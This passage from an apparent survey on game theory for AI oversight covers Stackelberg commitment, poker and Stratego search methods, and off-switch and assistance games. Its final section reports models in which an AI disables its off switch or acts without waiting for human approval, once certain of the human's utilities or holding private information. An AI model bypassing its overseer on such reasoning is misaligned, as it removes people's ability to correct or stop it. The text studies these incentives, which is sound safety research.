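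The leader needs commitment power because, once the follower has stayed, the leader would rather take the 10. Ling and colleagues justify assuming this power by appealing to repeated play, in which a follower would stop trusting a leader that broke its word. A later section covers how an overseer could commit itself.

Assigning the leader's position the payoffs (4.5, 0) would repair maxⁿ here, but only because exiting gives the follower 0. In the next table, the follower's payoff from exiting varies. The leader gets −2 if the follower exits, so the leader always wants the follower to stay.

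| Follower's payoff from exiting | Chance that the leader gives it the better ending | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 10 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 7.25 |
| 0 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.75 |
| 1 | 100% | −1 |

The leader's own position is the same in every row. Its value depends on what the follower could have had elsewhere in the tree, which an evaluation function looking only at this position cannot know. The function therefore has to return the leader's best payoff for each amount it might have to promise the follower:

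$$U(\mu) = 4.5 - 5.5\,\mu \qquad \text{for } -1 \le \mu \le 1,$$

where $\mu$ is the follower's expected payoff. Ling and colleagues call this function the enforceable payoff frontier. They credit the idea to a 2010 paper by Letchford and Conitzer, who did not name it.

The table also shows why no summary smaller than the frontier is enough. To lose nothing important about the leader's position, a summary has to give the right answer for every possible exit payoff between −1 and 1. Together those answers are the frontier, so anyone with the summary could reconstruct it. In this example the frontier is a straight line, which two points describe completely, but in a larger game it can have as many corners as there are endings below the position.

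### Passing frontiers up the tree

A program can compute frontiers backwards from the end of the game, much as minimax does with single values. The frontier of a final position is one point, the payoffs the rules assign. If the leader is to move, it can randomise between its moves, so the program joins points on the frontiers of the positions that can follow with straight lines and keeps the highest leader payoff for each promise. The result is the upper concave envelope of those frontiers.

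If the follower is to move, the program first has to remove promises that would not persuade it. The follower will accept a recommended move only if it expects at least as much as it could get by disobeying. The leader can make disobedience unattractive by committing to punish it, so the relevant threshold is the follower's best payoff from any other move when the leader then holds it down as far as possible. The program cuts off the part of each frontier below this threshold and takes the envelope of what remains. In symbols,

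$$U_s = \begin{cases} \operatorname{env}\{U_{s'}\} & \text{if the leader moves at } s,\\[2pt] \operatorname{env}\{U_{s'} \text{ restricted to } \mu \ge \tau(s')\} & \text{if the follower moves at } s, \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ runs over the positions one move on and $\tau(s')$ is the threshold for each.

In the stay/exit game, the follower can get 0 by exiting, so the program cuts the line off at $\mu = 0$. The remaining part runs from promising the follower 0, which is worth 4.5 to the leader, to promising 1, which is worth −1. The exit ending adds a point where both get 0, but the envelope drops it because it lies below the point worth 4.5, which is the highest left.

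The program then works forwards to find the strategy. It starts with a promise of 0, recommends staying, and carries the promise to the leader's position, where the leader can keep it only by tossing a fair coin. In a longer game, the leader may reach the same position with different promises to keep, and should play differently for each. The frontier is the same each time, since it depends only on the position and what can follow it, but the right point on it depends on the earlier promise. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (2021) notes that most earlier algorithms compute commitments that ignore history, even though the leader may benefit from remembering it.

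The leader cannot randomise over the follower's moves, so taking the envelope at the follower's positions requires the further assumption that the leader can toss a coin and recommend a move according to the result. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the follower can first leave with a payoff of 2. If it stays, the leader can persuade it to take either of two branches. The first gives the leader 2 and the follower 1, and the second gives the leader 1 and the follower 3. The follower would not stay for the first branch alone, so without recommendations the leader gets 1. By recommending each branch half the time and adapting its later play, the leader raises its average to 1.5, while the follower averages exactly the 2 it needs to stay.

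Recommendations also make the calculation much easier. In trees with chance events, Bošanský and colleagues compute the best commitment with recommendations in time proportional to the number of decision points multiplied by the number of endings. Without recommendations, the problem is NP-hard, so every known exact method becomes impractically slow on some large games.

The efficiency does not extend to Markov games. Bošanský and colleagues cite a result by Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues that finding the best commitment in these games is NP-hard, even with recommendations. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) adapts an approximation algorithm to compute commitments in them.

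### Promises that the leader cannot keep

Large games have too many positions for an exact calculation, so Ling and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate frontiers. Small errors can do much more harm here than in chess. If every estimate in a minimax search is within 0.01 of the truth, the value at the root is too, because taking maxima and minima never enlarges the largest error. But when interests diverge only in part, a tiny error in the follower's estimated payoff can change what the follower does, and the leader's loss can be of any size.

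Suppose that, in the stay/exit game, the follower's better ending gives it 0.99 instead of 1, and that exiting now gives the leader −10. The correct commitment is to choose this ending about 50.3% of the time, which gives the leader about 4.47. If the network estimates the follower's payoff as 1, the program still commits to choosing it exactly half the time. The follower then expects −0.005 from staying, so it exits and the leader gets −10. An error of 0.01 therefore lowers the leader's payoff by more than 14 points. Ling and colleagues call this an unfulfillable promise, because nothing the leader can do in that branch gives the follower the full 1.

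The leader may also be able to keep a promise but lose heavily by doing so. Suppose another ending gives the follower 1 and the leader −30. If the leader has promised the follower 1 in that branch, it must choose this ending. The coin toss then gives the leader 10 half the time and −30 the other half, an average of −10. If the leader had promised 0.99 instead, it would have lost only 1 in that branch.

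The ruinous error affects only promises between 0.99 and 1, so it barely changes an average over all promises. Ling and colleagues observed such promises in their tests when they trained the network to reduce the average squared error. They therefore based their guarantee on the largest error at any promise. In practice, they trained on the squared errors at the frontier's corners, which limit the largest error.

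The network is designed so that it cannot make promises that are impossible to keep. It describes each frontier by a small set of points joined by straight lines. One end point is fixed at the lowest payoff to which the leader can hold the follower, and the other at the highest payoff the follower can get if the two cooperate. Even if training goes badly, the program therefore never promises more than is possible, and the follower always has a reason to accept the recommendation. If each position's estimated frontier differs from the one computed from the positions below it by at most $\varepsilon$, the leader loses at most $2D\varepsilon$ compared with the best commitment, where $D$ is the depth of the game. With 20 moves and an error of 0.05, the loss is at most 2 points.

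Both guarantees require exact values for the follower's lowest and highest payoffs. If the program computes these from approximate strategies, it can still keep its promises, provided that the follower does better under the generous strategy than under the punishing one. But the leader may then get far less than the best possible commitment would give it, and is guaranteed only roughly what the network predicted at the start.

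### Experiments with learned frontiers

Ling and colleagues tested the method on two artificial games. In Tantrum, the leader repeatedly demands a concession and can respond to a refusal with a tantrum that lowers both sides' payoffs by 1. If conceding lowers the follower's payoff by 2, the threat of one tantrum is not enough, so the leader has to threaten tantrums in later rounds as well. With 25 rounds the game has over $10^{12}$ states, but its structure is simple enough to solve exactly for comparison. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the leader's threats are empty and it gets 0.

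In the second game, two players walk around a grid and collect two resources. Each player cares about only one resource, but they pool what they collect. The leader can threaten to stop moving unless the follower goes where the leader recommends.

The learned commitments were close to optimal in the 25-round Tantrum and on a 7-by-7 grid with four time steps, and did much better than the baselines. The game on a 9-by-9 grid with six time steps was too large to solve exactly, but the method still clearly beat a leader that simply collected its own resource while the follower responded as well as it could.

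Ling and colleagues also trained a network on versions of Tantrum in which the stakes varied from round to round, then tested it on 100 sets of stakes it had not seen. It was nearly optimal in short games, including some with higher stakes than in training. Its results worsened as the games grew longer, though it still beat a simple greedy rule. In some Tantrum positions, the estimated frontier remained badly wrong after training, but in the failure that Ling and colleagues examined, the program chose the best action.

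These results show that a program can learn frontiers, but both games suit the method unusually well. The leader's harshest punishment is obvious in both games, and its most generous treatment of the follower is also obvious in Tantrum. It is not clear that anyone has yet scaled learned frontiers to a game as complex as chess. More followers would also make the frontier harder to represent, because the leader would have to track a separate promise to each.

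The method also assumes that the follower's payoffs are known. An overseer rarely knows an AI agent's payoffs this precisely, and the thresholds in the backup rule depend on them. In the original stay/exit game, the leader could protect itself by promising the follower 0.2 instead of 0. This would lower the leader's payoff by 1.1 points and keep the follower from exiting as long as exiting was worth less than 0.2 to the follower. To guard against a larger mistake about the follower's payoffs, the leader would have to promise more, and if it had to promise more than about 0.82, it would be better off letting the follower exit.

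Two papers from 2026 relax this assumption in different ways, though neither estimates a frontier. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* models a leader who does not know which of several types of follower it faces. Its algorithm keeps a set of candidate commitments that includes an optimal one, and bounds how much worse the others can be.

*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model to predict how a follower will use resources in response to each incentive the leader might offer. The leader then uses these predictions to optimise its incentives. This avoids specifying the follower's payoffs, but the training data come from experts or rules of thumb. Optimisation may lead the leader to choose incentives unlike any in those data, where the predictions are least reliable.

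## Hidden information and simultaneous moves

In the previous section's two-state game, a player who knew the value of every action still could not tell how often to choose each one. This difficulty arose because the players' interests partly diverged, not because any information was hidden. Hidden information causes the same difficulty even when interests are strictly opposed, so a program for two-player poker, which is zero-sum, needs more than one number per position.

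An information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart. A poker player who has just picked up two kings faces 1,225 positions, one for each hand the opponent might hold, and they all belong to one information set. The player has to choose each action with the same probability in all of them, because a strategy can depend only on what the player knows. In chess, every information set contains a single position.

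Simultaneous moves fit the same definition. Matching pennies is the same game whether both players show their coins at once or one chooses first and covers the coin, because each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. A game tree can therefore represent any simultaneous choice by two players as two moves in a row, with the first hidden from the player who moves second.

Oversight can involve both hidden information and simultaneous moves. An AI agent may know its own plans and abilities, which the overseer has to infer from behaviour. The agent may also have to act without knowing which actions the overseer has chosen to check. Later sections cover off-switch models with private information and random audits. Agents also act many times between reviews. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions, each of which either follows its instructions or does not, and the overseer checks five. The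 other 15 allow $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ different histories, and the overseer has to respond to all of them in the same way unless it has other evidence to distinguish them.

### Why correct values are not enough

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a modified version of rock-paper-scissors to show the problem. The winner gets 2 points instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. The table gives Player 1's payoffs, and Player 2's are the negatives of these.

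| | Player 2: rock | Player 2: paper | Player 2: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Player 1: paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Player 1: scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

If Player 2 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, Player 1 expects $2s - p$ from rock, $r - 2s$ from paper and $2p - 2r$ from scissors. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and Player 1 will mix all three moves only if each is worth 0. This requires $p = 2s$ and $r = 2s$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, $s$ is 0.2, and $p$ and $r$ are each 0.4.

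Suppose Player 1 moves first in secret, and a program chooses that move by searching one move ahead. It evaluates each of the three resulting positions by assuming that both sides play the equilibrium, as a chess program ideally would. All three positions are worth 0, so the search rates playing rock every time as highly as the 40/40/20 mix. But an opponent who notices that the program always plays rock can play paper and win a point per round. Even choosing each move a third of the time loses, on average, a third of a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock.

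The values are correct only as long as Player 2 keeps playing 40/40/20. Player 2's best reply depends on how often Player 1 makes each move, including moves Player 1 did not make this time.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

If the game is small enough, a program can solve the whole tree without evaluation functions. The usual method is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. Two simulated players play many rounds, and at each information set they track how much better each action would have done than their actual strategy.

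In a small card game, both players put in one chip, and Player 1 draws a card that is equally likely to be strong or weak. With a strong card, Player 1 must bet another chip. With a weak card, Player 1 can fold and lose 1, or bluff by betting. Player 2 sees the bet but not the card, and can fold and lose 1, or call. After a call, Player 1 wins 2 with a strong card and loses 2 with a weak one.

In round 1, both players choose by tossing a coin. With a weak card, bluffing is worth 1 if Player 2 folds and −2 if Player 2 calls, for an average of −0.5. Folding is worth −1, so tossing a coin between bluffing and folding averages −0.75, which is 0.25 worse than always bluffing. A weak card comes up half the time, so the regret for bluffing is 0.125.

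Player 2's information set contains two positions. The strong card has weight 0.5, and the bluff has weight 0.25 because Player 1 bluffs with only half the weak cards. Calling is worth −2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = −0.5, folding is worth −0.75, and the coin toss is worth −0.625. The regret for calling is therefore also 0.125.

In general, the total regret for action $a$ at information set $I$ is

$$R(I,a)=\sum_{t}\left[v^t(I,a)-v^t(I)\right], \qquad v^t(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}P^t_{-i}(h)\,u^t_i(h,a).$$

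Here $t$ counts the rounds, $h$ runs over the positions in $I$, $u^t_i(h,a)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff after taking $a$ at $h$, and $v^t(I)$ is the value of the strategy the player used. The weight $P^t_{-i}(h)$, which Kovařík and colleagues call the counterfactual reach probability, is the chance of reaching $h$ if player $i$ does everything it can to get there. This weight leaves out the player's own earlier choices, so the player also learns about situations it currently avoids.

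In the next round, each player chooses actions in proportion to their total regrets and ignores those with negative totals.

| Round | Chance of bluffing | Chance of calling | Total regret: bluff, fold | Total regret: call, fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.125, −0.125 | 0.125, −0.125 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.125, 0.375 | 0.125, −1.125 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −0.25, 0.5 | 0.125, −1 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | −0.75, 0.5 | 0.125, −0.5 |

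Because Player 1 has stopped bluffing, Player 2's regret for not folding keeps growing, and by round 8 Player 2 never calls. Bluffing then becomes profitable again, and by round 11 Player 1 bluffs every time. The players' average strategies over all rounds approach the equilibrium, although the strategy from any single round is unreliable. In equilibrium, Player 1 bluffs with a third of weak cards and Player 2 calls two thirds of bets. If both players' average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from their average strategy.

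### Values that depend on beliefs

Large games still need a depth limit. One remedy is to attach values to beliefs instead of positions. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, let $r$, $p$ and $s$ now be Player 1's probabilities. They are also what a well-informed Player 2 would believe about the hidden move. Player 2 picks the reply that is worst for Player 1, so the value of this belief to Player 1 is

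$$V(r,p,s)=\min\{\,p-2s,\;\; 2s-r,\;\; 2r-2p\,\},$$

where the three terms are Player 1's payoffs against rock, paper and scissors. Always playing rock is now worth −1, equal thirds are worth −1/3, and only 40/40/20 is worth 0. A depth-one search that uses this function finds the equilibrium.

In a longer game, the function needs a belief about both players' secrets, covering every position that fits the public information. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) shows why with a small version of Battleships. Late in a game, the shots so far leave two possible places for each player's last ship, which makes four possible positions. The search has to include all four, even though the first player knows where its own ship is and can rule out two of them. If the search covered only the other two, the simulated opponent would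 also know where that ship is and would sink it within two turns. The first player needs at least three turns to win, so every shot would look hopeless.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that public information is necessary and sufficient as context for computing optimal values of this kind. In three games, they found that depth-limited CFR needed a close-to-optimal value network to produce strategies that were hard to exploit.

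The main drawback is the amount of computation required. In Texas hold'em, according to Brown and colleagues, such a function takes more than 2,000 numbers as input and returns more than 1,000. The program also has to recompute the values whenever the strategy above the depth limit changes, which happens hundreds of times in a single search. DeepStack, a poker program that used this approach, took over a million processor-core hours to train.

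### Letting the opponent choose a continuation

Brown and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs less computation. It stores several values per position, each assuming a different way the opponent might play the rest of the game. At the depth limit, the opponent picks one of these continuations. It must pick the same one throughout an information set, since otherwise it would be using information it does not have.

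In the modified rock-paper-scissors, the continuations could be "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". Player 2 picks the one that is worst for Player 1's mix. This gives the same minimum as before, so the search again finds 40/40/20. If Player 2 could pick a different continuation for each of Player 1's moves, it would win every round.

The search can go badly wrong if the list lacks an important continuation. If the list contains only rock and paper, Player 1's best mix is 80% paper and 20% scissors, with an apparent value of 0.4. A real opponent would play scissors and win an average of 1.6 points per round. One of Brown and colleagues' two methods for building the list guards against this by solving the search with the current list, adding the opponent's best response to the result, and repeating. In this example, it would add scissors immediately. The other method starts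 from a rough equilibrium strategy and makes the opponent fold, call or raise more often than in that strategy.

Brown and colleagues prove that the resulting strategy is part of an equilibrium if the list of continuations is long enough and the stored values are exact. In poker, they needed no more than ten continuations. The opponent chooses separately at each information set at the depth limit, so ten continuations at 100 information sets give $10^{100}$ strategies.

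They tested this in Modicum, a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, by having it play against two earlier champion programs. The table gives Modicum's winnings in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| No search during play | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
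| Search with several values per position | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Modicum's strategy took 700 core hours to compute, compared with about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8. Searching with a single value per position worked much better than not searching, even though it is unsound in theory. But the method requires a good approximate equilibrium before the search starts, which belief-based values do not need.

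### Safe subgame solving

The strongest poker programs compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, called a blueprint, and during play they refine the part they have reached. The simplest way to refine it is to assume that the opponent has also followed the blueprint so far. This often works but is unsafe, because an opponent who has played differently may hold cards that would be unlikely under the blueprint. The refined strategy can then be easier to exploit than the blueprint itself.

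Safe methods solve a modified subgame, called a gadget game, that lets the opponent choose how it reached the subgame. In the version called resolving, the opponent can also leave at the start and take the payoff it could have obtained against the blueprint. If the new strategy gives the opponent no reason to stay, that strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

However, this guarantee allows some very poor strategies. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows this with a version of matching pennies. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 then either guesses the choice or forfeits, and gets 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for forfeiting. Guessing by tossing a fair coin guarantees Player 1 an average of 0.5. Suppose that under the blueprint, Player 1 instead forfeits half the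 time and plays heads otherwise, averaging 0 against heads and −0.5 against tails.

In the resolving game, any strategy that does at least this well against both choices is an equilibrium. That includes the blueprint, because Player 1 loses nothing by forfeiting in the subgame if Player 2 never enters it. Another version of the gadget game, called max-margin, maximises the smallest improvement over the blueprint. Player 1 then plays heads 75% of the time and tails 25%, which improves both averages by 0.75. But this guarantees Player 1 only 0.25, half of what playing heads and tails equally often would guarantee. The blueprint did worse against tails, so improving both results equally leaves Player 1 weaker there.

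Kubíček and colleagues' refinement requires the opponent to enter every part of the subgame with at least a tiny probability. Forfeiting then lowers Player 1's expected payoff, so Player 1 stops doing it. If Player 2 is equally likely to have chosen heads or tails, the refinement allows any mix of the two replies. The guarantee then lies between 0 and 0.5, which is better than the blueprint's −0.5. The refinement does not single out the fair coin among these mixes.

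Kubíček and colleagues recommend basing the tiny probabilities on how often the opponent's blueprint would reach each part of the subgame. In tests on three small games, the refinement reduced exploitability by more than half in some cases. Combined with resolving, it performed about as well as unsafe solving and kept the safety guarantee. They left Texas hold'em and Fog of War chess to future work, so the benefit in large games is still uncertain.

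All these methods need a list of the positions relevant to what each player knows about the other's knowledge, what the other knows about that, and so on. The list has at most about 1.6 million positions in two-player Texas hold'em, but it can have $10^{18}$ in Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to.

*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) shortens the list by leaving out positions that matter only through long chains of such reasoning. It also proves that this can make a strategy easier to exploit. Suppose Player 1 privately learns a number from 1 to 100 that has no effect on the game, then plays matching pennies against an opponent who wins if the coins match. The blueprint plays heads 52% of the time whatever the number, so it loses at most 0.04 points per game on average. After learning the number, Player 1 re-solves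 its strategy for that number and treats its strategies for the other 99 as fixed. Since those strategies lean towards heads, Player 1 plays tails to compensate. It would do the same for every number, so it always plays tails, and an opponent who notices wins every game. In experiments on medium-sized games, however, the method always reduced exploitability.

### Results in poker, Fog of War chess and Stratego

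Poker was the first big success. In 2017, Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em by 147 ± 77 thousandths of a big blind per hand, according to Brown and colleagues. A later program, Pluribus, extended this success to six-player tables, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.

The Fog of War chess program Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16–4 and scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the best previous program. According to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Obscuro keeps a list of all positions consistent with its observations, usually under a million. On each move, it samples at most a few hundred of them, builds a subgame and solves it with a variant of CFR. It then repeatedly extends the game tree, guided by the current solution, and solves it again until time runs out.

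Obscuro departs from the theory in several ways. It uses a version of Zhang and Sandholm's shortcut, and it plays the final strategy from CFR although the convergence proof covers only the average. It also evaluates positions with Stockfish, as if both players could see the whole board. Stockfish's evaluations work partly because Fog of War chess resembles ordinary chess. When the researchers replaced Stockfish with a count of pieces and visible squares, the weaker version won only 15% of its games against the full program but scored 55% against the previous best. So some of Obscuro's strength comes from search, and much of the rest comes from a good evaluation function.

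Stratego involves far more hidden information, since each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over $10^{33}$ possible ways. In 2022, DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three on an online platform but did not clearly surpass the best humans. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that clearly surpasses them. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws, and won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) puts its training cost at under \$8,000, compared with an estimated \$3 million to \$4.5 million for DeepNash at current prices.

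Ataraxos learns by self-play, which tends to cycle through strategies without settling when information is hidden, as in the bluffing game. To prevent this, Sokota and colleagues use strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the strategy from becoming too extreme, early in training, then weaken it and make smaller updates. A second network is trained to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements from this network, plays out candidate moves in each and adjusts its strategy slightly towards the moves that did best.

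Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program he knew would not adapt to him, so the result is some evidence that Ataraxos is hard to exploit. But 20 games against a human are a much weaker test than play against trained attackers like those that beat KataGo.

Search is not always necessary for strong play. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information by self-play alone. After seven days on four graphics processors, the agent beat the game's two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

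All these programs play games whose rules and payoffs are known exactly, but an overseer doesn't know exactly what an AI agent wants or what it is hiding.

### More players and partly shared interests

CFR's convergence to equilibrium depends on the game having two players and being zero-sum. In other games, no-regret learners are only sure to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $\mu$ over combinations of everyone's actions from which no player $i$ gains by switching to one fixed action $a_i'$:

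$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[u_i(a)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\right] \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } a_i'.$$

In a game with several moves, $a_i'$ stands for a complete plan. "Coarse" means that players must decide whether to switch before they learn which action was drawn for them from $\mu$. No-regret learners approach such a distribution almost by definition, because low regret means that no fixed action would have done much better against what the other players actually did.

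The record can be stable even when the players' separate averages are not. Suppose the opera lover and the football lover from the first section alternate between meeting at the opera and meeting at the football. Each gets an average payoff of 1.5, and the opera lover would get only 1 by going to the opera every time. The record is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. But each player has gone to the opera half the time, and if they choose with separate coin tosses instead, they miss each other half the time and their average payoff falls to 0.75. The opera lover would then do better by always going to the opera, so the separate averages do not form an equilibrium.

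In every game, a no-regret learner's long-run average payoff is at least its security value, because it could have secured that much with a fixed strategy. In the second delegate game, this guarantees the overseer an average payoff of at least 1. Coarse correlated equilibria in that game give the overseer anything from 1 to 4, so the theory doesn't determine whether learning leads to trust or to permanent restriction.

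Safe subgame solving also loses its justification. It limits how much the opponent can gain, which protects the program only if the opponent's gains are the program's losses. When interests are mixed, the opponent may hurt the program without gaining anything, and a limit on the opponent's gains may rule out outcomes that both would prefer.

Programs may still play well without these guarantees. Pluribus did so at six-player poker, and Drabent points out that it had no theory behind it. Sokota and colleagues' methods set a record in Hanabi, a common-payoff card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. But those agents trained together, and Drabent notes that agents trained separately do badly when they have to cooperate. The negotiation game Diplomacy, covered in a later section, adds conflicting interests to this problem.

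## Overseer and AI with a shared goal but different information

Unlike in the delegate games, the overseer and the AI here have the same goal, but the overseer can still lose control because the two may know different things. The basic models of this case are common-payoff games. If the AI avoids its off switch in such a game, the reason must be a difference in information, human error or the payoff lost by asking the human.

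### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. The robot receives the same payoff as the human, but only the human knows $U$. The robot can act without consulting the human, which yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

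A human who makes no mistakes allows the action only if $U$ is positive, so waiting yields the larger of $U$ and 0. A robot that doesn't wait can get at most the larger of $E[U]$ and 0. The value of waiting is therefore

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0).$$

This is never negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is always at least as large as both $U$ and 0. It is positive if the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative.

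Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone and waiting instead of acting.

This works only if the robot treats the human's decision as evidence about $U$. If lightning might switch the robot off with some fixed probability, the robot would never gain by waiting for it instead of choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to add a shutdown term to a given utility function. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

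### How much human error the robot tolerates

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whatever the value of $U$. Waiting is then worth $6(1-e) - 4e = 6 - 10e$, which is better than acting as long as $e$ is below 40%, the probability that acting would do harm. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only if the human errs less often than the robot would by acting on its own.

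| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Gain from waiting | Human error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |

The robot's incentive to defer to the human shrinks as it learns what the human wants. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference, in which an AI that has already learned everything it can from people gains nothing by consulting them again.

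The robot would ask the human only if the gain from asking were at least as large as the utility lost by asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that if sending messages reduces utility at all, an AI that is certain of the human's utilities always disables the switch, even when the human is rational.

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by having the human allow the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$. A $\beta$ close to 0 means almost no mistakes, and a very large $\beta$ means that the human practically tosses a coin. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it prefers to wait when

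$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

as Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, the robot waits if $\mu$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range it bypasses the human, and below it the robot switches itself off.

Sometimes bypassing the human is clearly right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The worry is that a very capable AI might come to see adults the same way, and in the model it would then have no reason to defer to them.

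### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a one-round example of an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function by assuming that the person acts to maximise it. In an assistance game, the human can also choose actions to teach the AI. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the ideal pair as a pedagogic human, who picks informative actions, and a pragmatic robot, which interprets them as deliberate hints.

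Computing such a pair is difficult. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* solves the full game exactly only for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let the human and the assistant each learn a near-optimal policy in an online version of the game. Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) presented a system that assists players in a Minecraft environment with over $10^{400}$ possible goals.

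In these games, the AI defers to the human only as a way of maximising the human's payoff, because its objective doesn't reward deference separately. It therefore stops deferring whenever it calculates that deferring would leave the human worse off.

### When the AI has private information too

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the human knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and show that an AI that shares the human's payoff may then bypass a perfectly rational human.

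In their main example, a human asks an AI to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the AI doesn't know which. The AI writes code that is compatible with only one version, and the human cannot tell which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and the table shows the shared payoff from running it.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
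|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so the human stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so the human allows it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI does better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only with modern code. The human's rule stays the same, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that this is optimal. The AI accepts a small loss when legacy code runs on version 2.0. If it always waited, the human, who doesn't know the code type, would also block legacy code on version 1.0, where it is worth 3.

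An AI can always safely defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, the AI may defer less when the human learns more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always defers if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, and the expected payoff is 1. If the human sees the full number, the AI runs one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3.

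Garber and colleagues also prove that letting the AI send a limited message can make it defer less. They show how with a new example that has three operating systems and three types of code, with all nine combinations equally likely.

| | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 5 | 4 | −2 |
| System 2 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| System 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |

Without messages, the best plan is for the AI to wait every time and for the human to allow the code on systems 1 and 3, which gives an expected payoff of 14/9, or about 1.56. Suppose the AI can send one of two messages before it acts or waits. The best use of these is to distinguish Y from Z, so that the human allows Y only on system 1 and Z only on system 3. This leaves no message for X, so the AI runs X without waiting and accepts the loss of 1 on system 2. The expected payoff rises to 17/9, or about 1.89, and the AI now bypasses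 the human a third of the time. With a third message, the AI could identify all three types and would again wait every time, for an expected payoff of 2.

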